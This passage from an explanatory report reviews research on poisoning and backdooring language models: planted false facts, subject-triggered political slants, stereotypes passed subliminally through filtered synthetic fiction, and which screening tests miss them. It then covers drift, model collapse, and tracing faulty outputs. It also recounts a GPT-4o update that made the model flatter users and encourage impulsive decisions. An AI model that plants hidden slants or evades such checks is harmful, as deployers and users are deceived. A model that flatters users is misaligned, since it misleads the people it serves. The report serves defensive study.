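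Developers can also pick up falsehoods later, when they update a finished model with new text. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, simulated this with 52 well-established facts and models of up to 7 billion weights. The update consisted only of statements about those facts, in styles from news to forum posts, and the researchers varied the share that were false:

| Share of statements that were false | Answers that gave the false version |
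|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | Over 55%, up to about 64% |

The abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% to 100%, which overstates the effect at 50%. These shares also can't be compared with Zhang and colleagues' 0.1%, which was a share of all the training text. The share of answers that matched neither version stayed at roughly 25–35%, so the poison mostly replaced correct answers with false ones instead of making the models vague. Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, even though they presumably appeared often in pretraining.

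### Why negative slants looked easier to plant

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, ran more than 1,000 evaluations, mostly on a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights. They tried to slant answers about abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI, using backdoors triggered either by particular words or by the subject itself. Anyone who asks about the subject sets off the second kind, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything after the model is released.

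Another model, GPT-5-nano, rated the negativity of the answers from 0 to 1. The unaltered model scored 0.13. Attempts to plant a negative slant produced average scores between 0.17 and 0.48, depending on the method. Attempts to plant a positive slant produced averages between 0.11 and 0.15, close to the unaltered model's score. Das and colleagues conclude that negative slants are easier to plant.

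The scale exaggerates the difference. A score of 0.13 can fall by only 0.13 but rise by 0.87, and the grader's instructions define zero as "no negativity", so a neutral answer and a very positive one can both score zero. Das and colleagues' measurements of the training text are better evidence. On all three subjects, the positive answers were less predictable to the unaltered model than the negative ones (a perplexity of 7.53 against 6.03 for OpenAI), so a positive slant required a larger change. But this evidence comes from one model and three subjects. Zhang and colleagues' poison did produce a positive slant, making models favour a chosen product when measured against a rival product.

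The most negative result, 0.61 for Joe Biden, came from a model that had largely stopped working. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had dropped from 0.46 to 0.21, below the 0.25 expected from guessing. The more worrying method, which used GPT-4 to write the slanted training answers, reached 0.53 and left the MMLU score at 0.46, so a general exam would not have revealed the slant.

Das and colleagues tried to remove the slant with CROW and CleanGen, two of the defences in Halloran and Bhatt's comparison. CROW lowered MMLU scores considerably and left some negative slants largely intact. It also made some models with a planted positive slant more negative than the original model. CleanGen removed more of the slant with little loss of quality, but it doubles the computation because it runs a second, trusted model alongside the suspect one. An operator who already has a trusted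 model of similar quality would usually do better to deploy that instead.

### Traits that travel through unrelated text

In all of these attacks on language models, a careful reader could have found the poison, because it stated the false claim or expressed the slant. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that training data can also pass on a trait without any visible sign of it. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The same method passed on misaligned behaviour, a general tendency to give harmful answers. The finding is relevant in practice because developers often train models on text written by other models.

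One explanation starts from how a system prompt affects a model. An instruction to love owls slightly changes the probability of every response, even a list of numbers. For a response r to a prompt p under a system prompt s, the approximation is

log P(r given p and s) ≈ ψ(s) · φ(p, r)

where ψ(s) is a list of numbers that describes the system prompt's effect, φ(p, r) is a list that describes the prompt and response, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The teacher's responses lean slightly towards ψ(s), so a student that learns to imitate them moves in that direction too.

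Each example's lean is tiny, but the leans add up while random differences between examples mostly cancel. Crafted changes to pictures work the same way. With 3,700 examples, a lean one twentieth as large as the random variation would add up to about three times the remaining noise (0.05 × 3,700 = 185, against √3,700 ≈ 61). *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) similarly proposes that the student learns a direction in the teacher's internal activity. Traits that researchers could not produce by adding that direction to a model by hand also did not pass to students.

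### Stereotypes in stories and code

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, used this effect to plant particular prejudices. They deliberately weakened a teacher model's safety training, stated a stereotype as fact in its system prompt, and had it write fiction and code. They then filtered out anything that mentioned the stereotyped group or hinted at it. One text that passed the filters, from the set built on a stereotype about Muslims, was an outline for a zombie story. They then trained student models on up to 3,700 pieces of fiction, or on at least several thousand pieces of code.

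The researchers measured the students with BBQ's score for ambiguous questions, multiplied by 100 and calculated for the targeted group alone. They tested four stereotypes and reported each one's highest score at any stage of training, which flatters the attack. Averages from their results at fixed stages, each a number of complete passes through the fiction (epochs), are somewhat lower:

| Average rise in bias score | Highest for each stereotype | After 3 epochs | After 6 epochs |
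|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 25.2 | 21.6 | 22.0 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 19.5 | 19.3 | 17.0 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 16.4 | 13.5 | 15.5 |

The choice of peak values changes the effect by at most a few points. For scale, a model scores 25 if it names a person in 60% of ambiguous questions and about 71% of those answers follow the stereotype. In Llama, the bias was also specific to Muslims. After three epochs, its score for them had risen by 31.7 points, while its average for other religious groups had fallen by 3.0.

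Code transmitted the stereotypes less effectively, with average rises of 15.8 points for Llama but only 5.5 for OLMo and 2.5 for Mistral. Solutions to mathematics problems did not transmit them at all, which Cho and colleagues suggest is because mathematics leaves a writer too few free choices for a slant to build up.

Both the weakened teacher and the stereotype in its prompt were necessary. Without the stereotype, the weakened teacher's fiction raised Llama's score by only 4.7 points, and an ordinary teacher with the stereotype lowered it by 3.4. Cho and colleagues attribute about 78% of the effect to the prompt, but that division is misleading because the prompt did not raise the score without the weakened teacher.

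They also report that the students' general abilities barely changed, with losses of at most 0.12 percentage points. The units are doubtful, because one reported change is 0.04 on a test of fewer than 1,000 programming problems, where a single problem is worth at least 0.1 percentage points. If the figures are fractions, Llama lost 12 percentage points on science questions and 9 on arithmetic, which a developer could easily notice.

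### How far the effect reaches

The risk is greatest when the student model comes from the same family as the teacher. When Cho and colleagues trained Mistral on Llama's fiction, the average rise after three epochs was 6.6 points instead of 19.3, and OLMo's score fell by 2.7. The religious stereotype transferred more easily between families, and Llama's fiction raised that score by as much as 23.2 points in Mistral and in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The religion scores are all multiples of about 1.2 points, which suggests that the test had only about 80 questions. Small differences between these scores therefore mean little, but a rise of 23 points is hard to attribute to chance.

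Researchers disagree about whether subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to share a model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found no transfer of animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen. After training on numbers generated by OLMo, Qwen named cats 1.2% of the time, down from 2.0%. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that teacher and student need not share initial weights, training data, size or architecture, although transfer may work in only one direction between two models. The second study used base models, which have had no chat training, so both results may be right.

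The role of the training method is also disputed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The later *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found the effect without low-rank adaptation. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), more complex behaviours also transferred, namely a backdoor, better letter counting and a tendency to cheat in agent tasks, but the results depended heavily on the exact set-up. An attacker who doesn't know how a victim will train a model therefore can't rely on such an attack.

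Rewriting was the most effective defence in Halloran and Bhatt's tests, but it is vulnerable to subliminal learning. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a model with a favourite animal paraphrased text faithfully, and student models trained on the paraphrases picked up the preference. The preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. A developer who rewrites data to remove an outsider's poison may therefore introduce the rewriting model's own slant.

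### What screening can catch

Filters that check each text separately do badly at catching this kind of poisoning. Cho and colleagues ran two safety models over about 30,000 of their poisoned examples. The models flagged several hundred, mostly for violence and dark themes in fiction, but none for the planted stereotype.

Cho and colleagues had more success with a statistical test of the whole dataset. For each response r to a prompt p, they measured how much more likely the response became when they put the suspected stereotype in the system prompt:

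w = log P(r given p and the stereotype) − log P(r given p)

The test averages w over the dataset for the stereotype and for 20 harmless sentences of the same grammatical form, such as sentences about volcanoes or glaciers. It flags the dataset if the stereotype's average is more than three standard deviations above the mean for the harmless sentences.

The test flagged 15 of 24 poisoned datasets and none of 12 clean ones. Twelve clean datasets are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a test that wrongly flagged one clean dataset in five would still clear all 12 about 7% of the time. The test caught the religious stereotype in all six datasets poisoned with it, but caught the stereotype of men as leaders in only one of six. Cho and colleagues say that stronger biases are easier to detect, but their OLMo results do not fit that claim. The test missed the fiction that raised OLMo's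 gender score by 22.3 points and caught the fiction that raised its race score by 8.9.

The test also requires the developer to guess the stereotype in advance, and every extra guess adds another chance of a false alarm. The developer also needs the model that wrote the data, because even clean datasets crossed the threshold when a model from a different family did the scoring. Someone who downloads a dataset of unknown origin may not know which model to use.

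Other checks avoid these problems. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that* suggests tracking where synthetic data came from and testing the model that generated it. Developers can also test their own model for bias before and after fine-tuning. The stereotypes in Cho and colleagues' study were easy to find this way, even though they were invisible in the training data, because the trained student models applied them on the BBQ bias benchmark and in free conversation. Such a test works whatever the source of the bias, but only for the groups and subjects it covers.

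### When the builder plants the slant

Das and colleagues treat the model's builder as the attacker. A builder can poison all of the fine-tuning data and then publish the model on a sharing site such as Hugging Face, where other companies adopt it knowing little about how it was trained. Solans and colleagues had raised a similar case in 2020, in which the developer of a tool for predicting reoffending selects training data that disadvantages one group.

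Training a model on data that makes it unfair or slanted is not obviously an attack. In NIST's taxonomy, an attack on integrity makes a system perform against its intended purpose, and the builder normally decides what that purpose is. Choosing data to change what a model learns is not enough to count as poisoning, because every developer does it, for example when training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests.

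Whether a slant that the builder deliberately adds counts as an attack depends on what the builder told other people. If a company downloads an assistant described as neutral, a concealed slant defeats the company's purpose just as poisoning by an outsider would. It makes sense to call this an attack on the deployer and the users, though not on the builder. If a political party openly publishes a chatbot that argues for its programme, nobody is deceived and there is no attack, however one-sided the answers. An employee who plants a slant against the builder's wishes attacks the builder as well.

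Someone who finds a poisoned model would normally report it to the developer and wait for a repair, but that is useless if the developer planted the slant on purpose. The developer can also blame the slant on ordinary training data, and disproving that would take records of how the developer chose the data, or the instructions given to the staff who wrote the training answers.

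## Damaged data and drift without an attacker

Training data can bias or degrade a model without anybody intending it. A nurse may record the wrong diagnosis, or a software update may empty a field that the model relies on. Data corrupted this way is wrong from the start, whereas drift makes accurate data out of date. Cleaning old records repairs corruption, but correcting for drift requires new data.

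### Random errors and errors in one direction

Accidental corruption often starts with a label error, a wrong answer in the training records. It can also start in the *pipeline*, the chain of software that carries data from its source to the model. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, a review of medical AI, notes that switching a hospital to revised data standards can introduce technical errors that make a model less accurate until somebody corrects them. Records may also be missing, or duplicated so that they count twice in training. Even when every record is correct, a sample may be unrepresentative because some kinds of record are too common or too rare.

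Whether such errors degrade a model or bias it depends mostly on where they fall. Let p be the true probability that a person with certain features qualifies for a loan. If clerks flip a share ρ of all labels at random, the records show a different probability p′:

p′ = (1 − ρ)p + ρ(1 − p), which gives p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ρ)(p − ½)

With ρ = 0.1, every probability moves a fifth of the way towards ½ but stays on the same side of it. With enough data, a model that accepts people above ½ would therefore make the same decisions as before. But the pattern is weaker, so the model needs roughly 1.6 times as many records to learn it equally well. Without the extra records, it makes more mistakes about everyone.

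Now suppose the clerks wrongly record a share ρ of the qualified people in group B as unqualified and make no other errors:

p′ = (1 − ρ)p for group B

With ρ = 0.2, p′ exceeds ½ only if p exceeds 0.625. If the model can tell the groups apart, directly or through correlated features, it will reject members of group B whose true probability lies between 0.5 and 0.625 and accept equally qualified members of group A. More data with the same fault doesn't help, and an equalized odds test on the same records can miss the bias. This damage can come from deliberate poisoning or from carelessness in a single office.

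Random errors can affect groups unequally because they cancel out only in large numbers. An average over 100 records has ten times the random error of an average over 10,000. A model can therefore be noisier for a small group even when the clerks who record the data treat everyone alike.

Unrepresentative samples also cause problems when a model is used in a new place. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a study of several hospitals, found that models built at academic hospitals worked in community hospitals, but not the reverse. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* tested one breast-screening model on scans from three types of machine. Setting a separate alarm threshold for each type cut the number of flagged scans by nearly a third. If clinics serving one group mostly used the type that a shared threshold suited worst, the difference in equipment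 would show up as a bias against that group.

### Which part of the distribution moves

Write X for a model's inputs and Y for the correct answers. Their joint distribution P(X, Y), the probability of each combination, splits into factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X) = P(Y) × P(X given Y)

The main types of drift differ in which factor changes.

| | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
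|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y given X) | A clinic starts to see older patients, whose symptoms mean what they always did |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | A disease becomes rarer but looks the same in those who have it |
| Concept drift | P(Y given X) | Possibly P(X) | A benefit rule changes, so the same application now deserves a different answer |

The middle column alone is not enough to tell the types apart, because label shift also changes P(Y given X). For example, when a disease becomes rare, the same symptoms are less likely to mean that a patient has it. To distinguish label shift from other changes in P(Y given X), an analyst has to check whether P(X given Y) stayed the same.

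Real events often involve more than one type of drift. When COVID-19 arrived, hospitals began to use new diagnosis codes. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* reports that this changed both how often each code appeared and how the codes related to one another, and that models trained on older codes performed worse from 2020 onwards.

### A falling base rate

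Label shift can make a model's alarms much less reliable even if the model works exactly as before. Take a screening model with 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of people who have a disease) and 90% specificity (it clears 90% of people who don't), and screen 1,000 people:

| | 20% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 180 of 200 | 45 of 50 |
| False alarms | 80 of 800 | 95 of 950 |
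| All alarms | 260 | 140 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 69% | 32% |

If the rate falls to 5% in one group only, an alarm about a member of that group is correct less than half as often as an alarm about anyone else. The equalized odds difference (EOD) remains zero because the true and false positive rates are still 90% and 10% in both groups. The statistical parity difference (SPD) rises from zero to 0.12, the gap between alarm rates of 26% and 14%. An operator who monitors only EOD would miss the change, although doctors and patients would notice it.

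If the operator knows the new rate, the repair is simple. Write π for the old share of people with the disease and π′ for the new one. The odds that a flagged person is ill become

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

Here the old odds are 180 to 80, or 2.25, and the correction factor is 0.21. Multiplying them gives new odds of 0.47, equivalent to the 32% in the table.

Low base rates also explain how a model can score well in tests and still exhaust staff with false alarms. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* examined version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals use to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Across 227,091 hospital stays, its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than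 one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The rarity of the condition doesn't affect this measure, but it does affect the share of alarms that are correct, which was low in this study.

### Fairness training that corrects for an old gap

Developers can train a model to keep the gap between groups small, but the correction is fitted to the data they had at the time. Suppose 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 qualify in the training data, and the features show exactly who does. A developer requires the model to accept half of each group. For every 100 people in each group, the most accurate way to do this is to reject 10 of the 60 qualified people in group 1 and accept 10 of the 60 unqualified people in group 2.

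After release, the gap in qualifications closes, and half of each group is qualified. The model still rejects one in six qualified people in group 1, so it accepts 42% of that group. It also still accepts one in six unqualified people in group 2, so it accepts 58% of that group. The fairness training has created a gap of 17 percentage points between two equally qualified groups, while a model without that training would have had no gap.

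Roh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts*, analysed this problem in general. They measure the link between group and label by

c = P(Y = 1 given S = 1) − P(Y = 1 given S = 0)

which falls from 0.20 to zero in the example. If the sizes of the groups and the overall share of qualified people stay fixed, c is proportional to the ordinary correlation coefficient. Their remedy is to resample the training data until its c matches the new value, and then to run the fairness training.

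On artificial data where c had fallen to a tenth of its training value, one fairness method left a gap of 0.108 between a group's acceptance rate and the overall rate. Resampling before applying the method reduced the gap to 0.003. When c fell only by half, the same fairness method left a gap of 0.048, much smaller than the 0.173 gap of a model with no fairness training.

The remedy requires an estimate of the new c, which can only be made with the correct answers for some recent cases. In a test with US income records from the 1990s and 2010s, the estimate from 1,000 recent records was 0.140, close to the true value of 0.147. But Roh and colleagues prove a much looser guarantee, which requires 876 records from each group for 95% certainty that the error is below 0.1. An error of 0.1 would be about two-thirds of the true value in this test.

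### Models that shape their own training data

Sometimes a model causes the drift itself. If a hospital orders a confirming test only for patients its model flags, many missed cases will enter the records as healthy. The next version trains on those records and misses more patients like the ones missed before. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) describes how a model's outputs can amplify its distortions when they return to later datasets as labels or observations.

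Language models can create a similar loop through the web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that 24% of crawlable pages contained text written or edited by AI in August 2026, with the share growing by 8.1 percentage points a year. They estimate the share at 11.6% on the best-connected sites and 27.5% on the least connected, such as those of small businesses and local clubs.

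Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied what happens when each model learns from its predecessor's output. In early *model collapse*, the models lose the rare cases in the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and has often lost most of its variety. The main cause is that each model learns from a finite sample. Further errors arise when a model cannot represent the data fully or when training fits the model imperfectly.

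*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the sampling problem with a die. If ten rolls produce no 2, which happens 16% of the time, and somebody reweights the die to match those rolls, it will never show a 2 again. In general, an item that makes up a share q of the data is absent from a sample of size M with probability (1 − q)^M. Shumailov and colleagues show that if the sampling and reweighting repeat indefinitely, the item disappears with probability 1 − q. Each face of the die therefore has a 5 in 6 chance of disappearing, and an item that makes up 1% of a text collection has a 99% chance.

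They also tested the effect on a small language model by fine-tuning it first on Wikipedia text and then repeatedly on its own outputs. The first version had a perplexity of 34 on real text. Later generations, trained without real data, scored 20 to 28 points higher (worse). When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, the model degraded only slightly.

### How serious model collapse is

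One objection to these findings is that older web data remains available when a new model comes out. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained sequences of small language models on children's stories. Errors on test stories rose when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the output to all the earlier data.

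They explain the difference with a linear model. If new data replaces old, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of generations n. If data accumulates, generation i adds only 1/i² as much:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … < 1.65, however many generations follow

If each generation trains on a larger but entirely synthetic dataset, the terms are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their sum grows slowly without limit, so a larger dataset alone does not protect the model.

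This result is less reassuring because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the stories, so the "real" data was itself synthetic. Also, when Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures of faces, accumulation preserved broad variation, such as gender, but the models seemed to stop generating details such as glasses.

Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In an early version of Shumailov and colleagues' experiment, perplexity rose, fell back and settled at 12.5–50% above the first model's. This counts as collapse if the definition includes any lasting loss, but not if it requires the error to keep growing. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic predictions rest mainly on unrealistic set-ups that discard all earlier data. They take the loss of rare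 data seriously, and note that it could harm marginalised groups most. For example, a dialect with few speakers is rare in the training data.

The theoretical argument was still unresolved in 2026. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* notes that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

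Larger experiments have been more encouraging. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights. Given a large data budget, models trained on a mix of one third rephrased web text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than those trained on web text alone. Training only on textbooks that a model had written from keywords gave noticeably worse results. *It's All Training* (2026) trained models entirely on synthetic text derived from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. A model with 600 million weights beat identical models trained on Wikipedia or educational PDFs by 11 to 17 points. To get this result, the developers had to force variety into the data, because a large model prompted with rotating instructions kept producing a narrow range of questions.

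These results do not refute the proof. The successful synthetic texts were reworkings of human writing, whereas the theory concerns data that a model generates from what it has learned. Neither experiment followed the loop through many generations. On present evidence, a general collapse is unlikely while developers keep human text in the training data, and about three quarters of web pages still contained no AI text in August 2026. A gradual loss of rare material is more plausible, and harder to notice because rare material hardly affects average scores.

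### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a faulty training signal spoiled an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The problem was clear by 27 April, and staff changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. The next day they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

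OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

To illustrate how that can happen with invented numbers, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and user approval has 10%, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.77 to 0.63. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards it.

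The users' clicks were genuine, so nobody had damaged the records in the ordinary sense. But training treated a thumbs-up as a label for a good answer, and that label was wrong in a consistent direction. Like the clerks' errors about group B, these errors do not average out as more feedback arrives.

OpenAI's trial of the update with a small number of users had the same weakness, because it also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Those users seemed to like the update, and OpenAI's other evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company overruled them because of the positive results. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said each change had looked beneficial individually, so the feedback signal may not have been the only cause.

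### Drift in hospitals

Medicine has some of the best-documented cases of drift, because hospitals keep dated records of both predictions and outcomes. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019. Among 100 of the later patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than it would have at its original accuracy. This is a loss of roughly 9 percentage points of sensitivity and 8 of specificity.

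*From prediction to practice* examines the causes of drift in a hospital model that predicted which patients would miss their MRI appointments. The hospital ran the model for 13 months on 5,882 appointments without acting on its predictions. Its AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.61, a loss of more than a quarter of its small advantage over guessing. The mix of appointments had changed, with prostate scans rising from 2–3% of the total in the training years to 5% during the trial. The model's most useful feature was the reason for the appointment, which staff had left blank in about 13–15% of cases between 2015 and 2019, but in only 5–6% by the time the hospital began to use the predictions. If staff had become more careful, their better record-keeping made the pattern the model had learned less useful.

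*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two hospitals and found no significant change in AUROC between years. But the predicted probabilities for sepsis and delirium matched the observed frequencies less well over time, and the alert rate rose at one hospital.

### What monitors can detect

A drift monitor compares recent data with data from a reference period. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* used a 14-day rolling window. The calculation is simple for a single category. If prostate scans normally make up 2.5% of appointments, a window of 500 appointments should contain about 12.5 of them, with a standard deviation of 3.5. A count of 50, or 10%, is more than ten standard deviations above that.

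Such an alarm shows that the inputs have changed, not that the model has become worse. It can also fail to go off when a change seems likely to matter. In the same study, two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of a heart test with no detectable shift in their data, while another hospital's data shifted when the number of certain blood tests changed.

Tracking an overall score does not reliably reveal drift. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* found that AUROC barely moved during COVID-19 or under most of the researchers' artificial shifts. A base-rate change can leave AUROC unchanged, and an average over many diseases can hide a decline in one.

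A monitor can also track the model's outputs. For the screening model above, the share of people flagged, a, depends on the disease rate π:

a = 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π), which gives π = (a − 0.1) / 0.8

If a, the share of people flagged, falls from 26% to 14%, the formula gives a new disease rate of 5% without waiting for diagnoses. But this assumes pure label shift. Suppose instead that the disease rate is still 20% but the symptoms have changed, so that the model now catches only 30% of cases. It then flags 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 14% of people, the same share as before. An operator who trusted the formula would conclude that the disease rate had fallen to 5%, when the model was actually missing 70% of the people who had the disease.

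Such monitors can miss concept drift entirely. If P(Y given X) changes and P(X) does not, the inputs and the outputs of an unchanged model look the same as before, so no statistical test on them can detect the change. Detecting it requires correct answers, which often arrive late. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* followed women for 39 months to establish which cancers Google's mammography system and human readers had missed. A monitor that waited for the same evidence would describe the model's performance more than three years earlier. When the researchers ran the system at 12 current sites, they did find a shift that required them to reset its alarm threshold.

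Confirmed diagnoses arrive late, and enough of them must also accumulate before a decline can be detected. Suppose a model's sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80%. With 64 confirmed cases, the measured sensitivity has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the 10-point fall is just large enough to distinguish from chance. If 5% of patients have the disease, collecting 64 cases takes about 1,280 patients. Collecting as many from a group that makes up a tenth of patients takes about 12,800 patients overall, so a decline that affects only a small group is likely to go unnoticed for longest.

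## Establishing which cause produced a bad output

A drift monitor can show that a model has become worse without showing why. After an incident, investigators have to work backwards from the output to its cause.

### What it means to call something the cause

Investigators usually use a *counterfactual* test, which means checking whether the output would have been bad without the suspected cause. If they suspect the input, they compare the output with the model's response to a neutral version of the same request. If they suspect a dataset, they compare it with the output of a model trained in the same way without the suspect data. If they suspect drift, they compare it with the output of a model retrained on recent data.

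Language models usually pick among likely words at random, so the same input can produce a good answer once and a bad one the next time. The test then compares rates. If 20% of answers are bad with a suspect page in the model's input and 5% are bad without it, then at least

(0.20 − 0.05) / 0.20 = 75%

of the bad answers given with the page depended on it. Nobody can tell from these rates which individual answers those were.

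The removal test fails when either of two causes is enough to produce the bad output. Suppose two planted pages make the same false claim and either one can mislead a chatbot. Removing just one page doesn't change the answer, so the test wrongly suggests that neither page is responsible. The answer becomes correct only when both are removed. GDI may have run into this problem when it blocked suspect sites from Claude's searches.

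An investigator can remove suspected causes in combination, but ten of them already have 1,024 combinations. This method can also implicate a page that played no part in the original answer, if that page reaches the model only after another is removed. The investigator can detect this error only with a log of what the system fetched for the original answer.

The test also fails when thousands of documents each contribute a little, because removing any one of them makes no noticeable difference even though the set is clearly a cause. Suppose a model starts with log-odds of −2 for a false claim, and 1,000 documents each add 0.004. Together they raise the log-odds to +2 and the probability of the claim to 0.8808. Removing one document would lower the probability to 0.8804, and removing all of them would lower it to 0.12.

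*Data Shapley*, one of the methods that Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) review in *dattri-LLM*, divides the effect between such causes. It averages the change an item makes when added to different subsets of the other items. Whichever of the two planted pages is added first produces the whole effect and the second adds nothing, so each gets a half. These shares measure contribution rather than fault. Calculating them exactly would need a separate training run for every subset of the training data.

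### Which tests to run first

It makes sense to start with the cheapest test, because its result may make the expensive ones unnecessary.

| Test | Result | What the result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the same input on the same model version | Bad output recurs | A one-off fault |
| | Never recurs in n attempts | A failure rate above about 3/n, with 95% confidence |
| Remove the retrieved material | Still bad | That this material was necessary |
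| | No longer bad | That the question and the weights were enough |
| Run the same input on an earlier version | Also bad | That the latest update was necessary |
| | Good | That the input alone would mislead any version |
| Search the training data | Suspect text found | Only that the model never met it |
| | Not found | Direct copying, if the search covered all the data |
| Retrain without the suspect data | Still bad | That this data was necessary |
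| | No longer bad, in several runs | That the remaining data was enough |

Replaying the request requires the model version, the settings and the whole input, including the system prompt, the earlier conversation and copies of any fetched pages. A page's address is not enough, because somebody may have edited the page since.

Rare outputs are hard to reproduce even with a perfect log. In *Tencent probes abusive language incident involving Yuanbao AI assistant* (2026), TechNode reported that Tencent's assistant had insulted users who asked it to modify code. Tencent ruled out user actions and human intervention, and blamed a low-probability error in generating text. This explanation doesn't identify what causes the error. If such an error occurs once in 100,000 replies, an investigator needs about 300,000 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it again.

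An investigator can separate drift from a faulty update by running both the old and new versions of the model on old and recent cases. If both versions do well on old cases and badly on recent ones, the update did not cause the problem. Concept drift needs a further check, because rerunning a case only repeats the original answer. If that answer was correct under the rules in force when training ended, the model is out of date.

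### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI used several of these tests on a mostly harmless fault, which it describes in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Staff later split the responses by the personality setting that users had chosen. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so mentions per response were about 78 times as common there as elsewhere:

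(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

If the habit of using creature words had come from an internet trend, it would have spread more evenly. The Nerdy personality's system prompt asked for playful language, which could have fully explained the habit, but during training it also grew in samples without that prompt. OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, a reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with creature words.

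Mentions of goblins fell after OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026. They rose again with GPT-5.5, which never had that personality, so by then the Nerdy prompt was not needed to produce them. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. OpenAI thinks training had rewarded the habit, and that model-written answers then carried it into later training data. The company both removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, so if the goblins disappear from later models, that alone won't show how much each change contributed.

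### Tracing an output to training examples

Developers can rarely afford to retrain a large model without each suspect example. *Data attribution* estimates the result from the finished model instead. Its best-known method, *influence functions*, predicts how the loss on an output q would change if the developer removed one training example z:

change in L(q) ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training examples. The gradient ∇L(z) measures how the loss on z changes with each weight. The Hessian H measures how sharply the average training loss curves around the finished weights, and its inverse converts the gradient into the distance the weights would move without z. Multiplying this movement by ∇L(q) gives the change in the loss on q. A positive result means q would become less likely without z, so z supported it.

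Suppose a model with one weight θ learns the average of 100 numbers by minimising the mean of (θ − z)²/2. The average is 5 and the suspect number is 25. The gradient for that number is −20 and H is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the number would lower θ by 20/100 = 0.20. The average of the other 99 numbers is 4.798, so the actual fall is 0.202.

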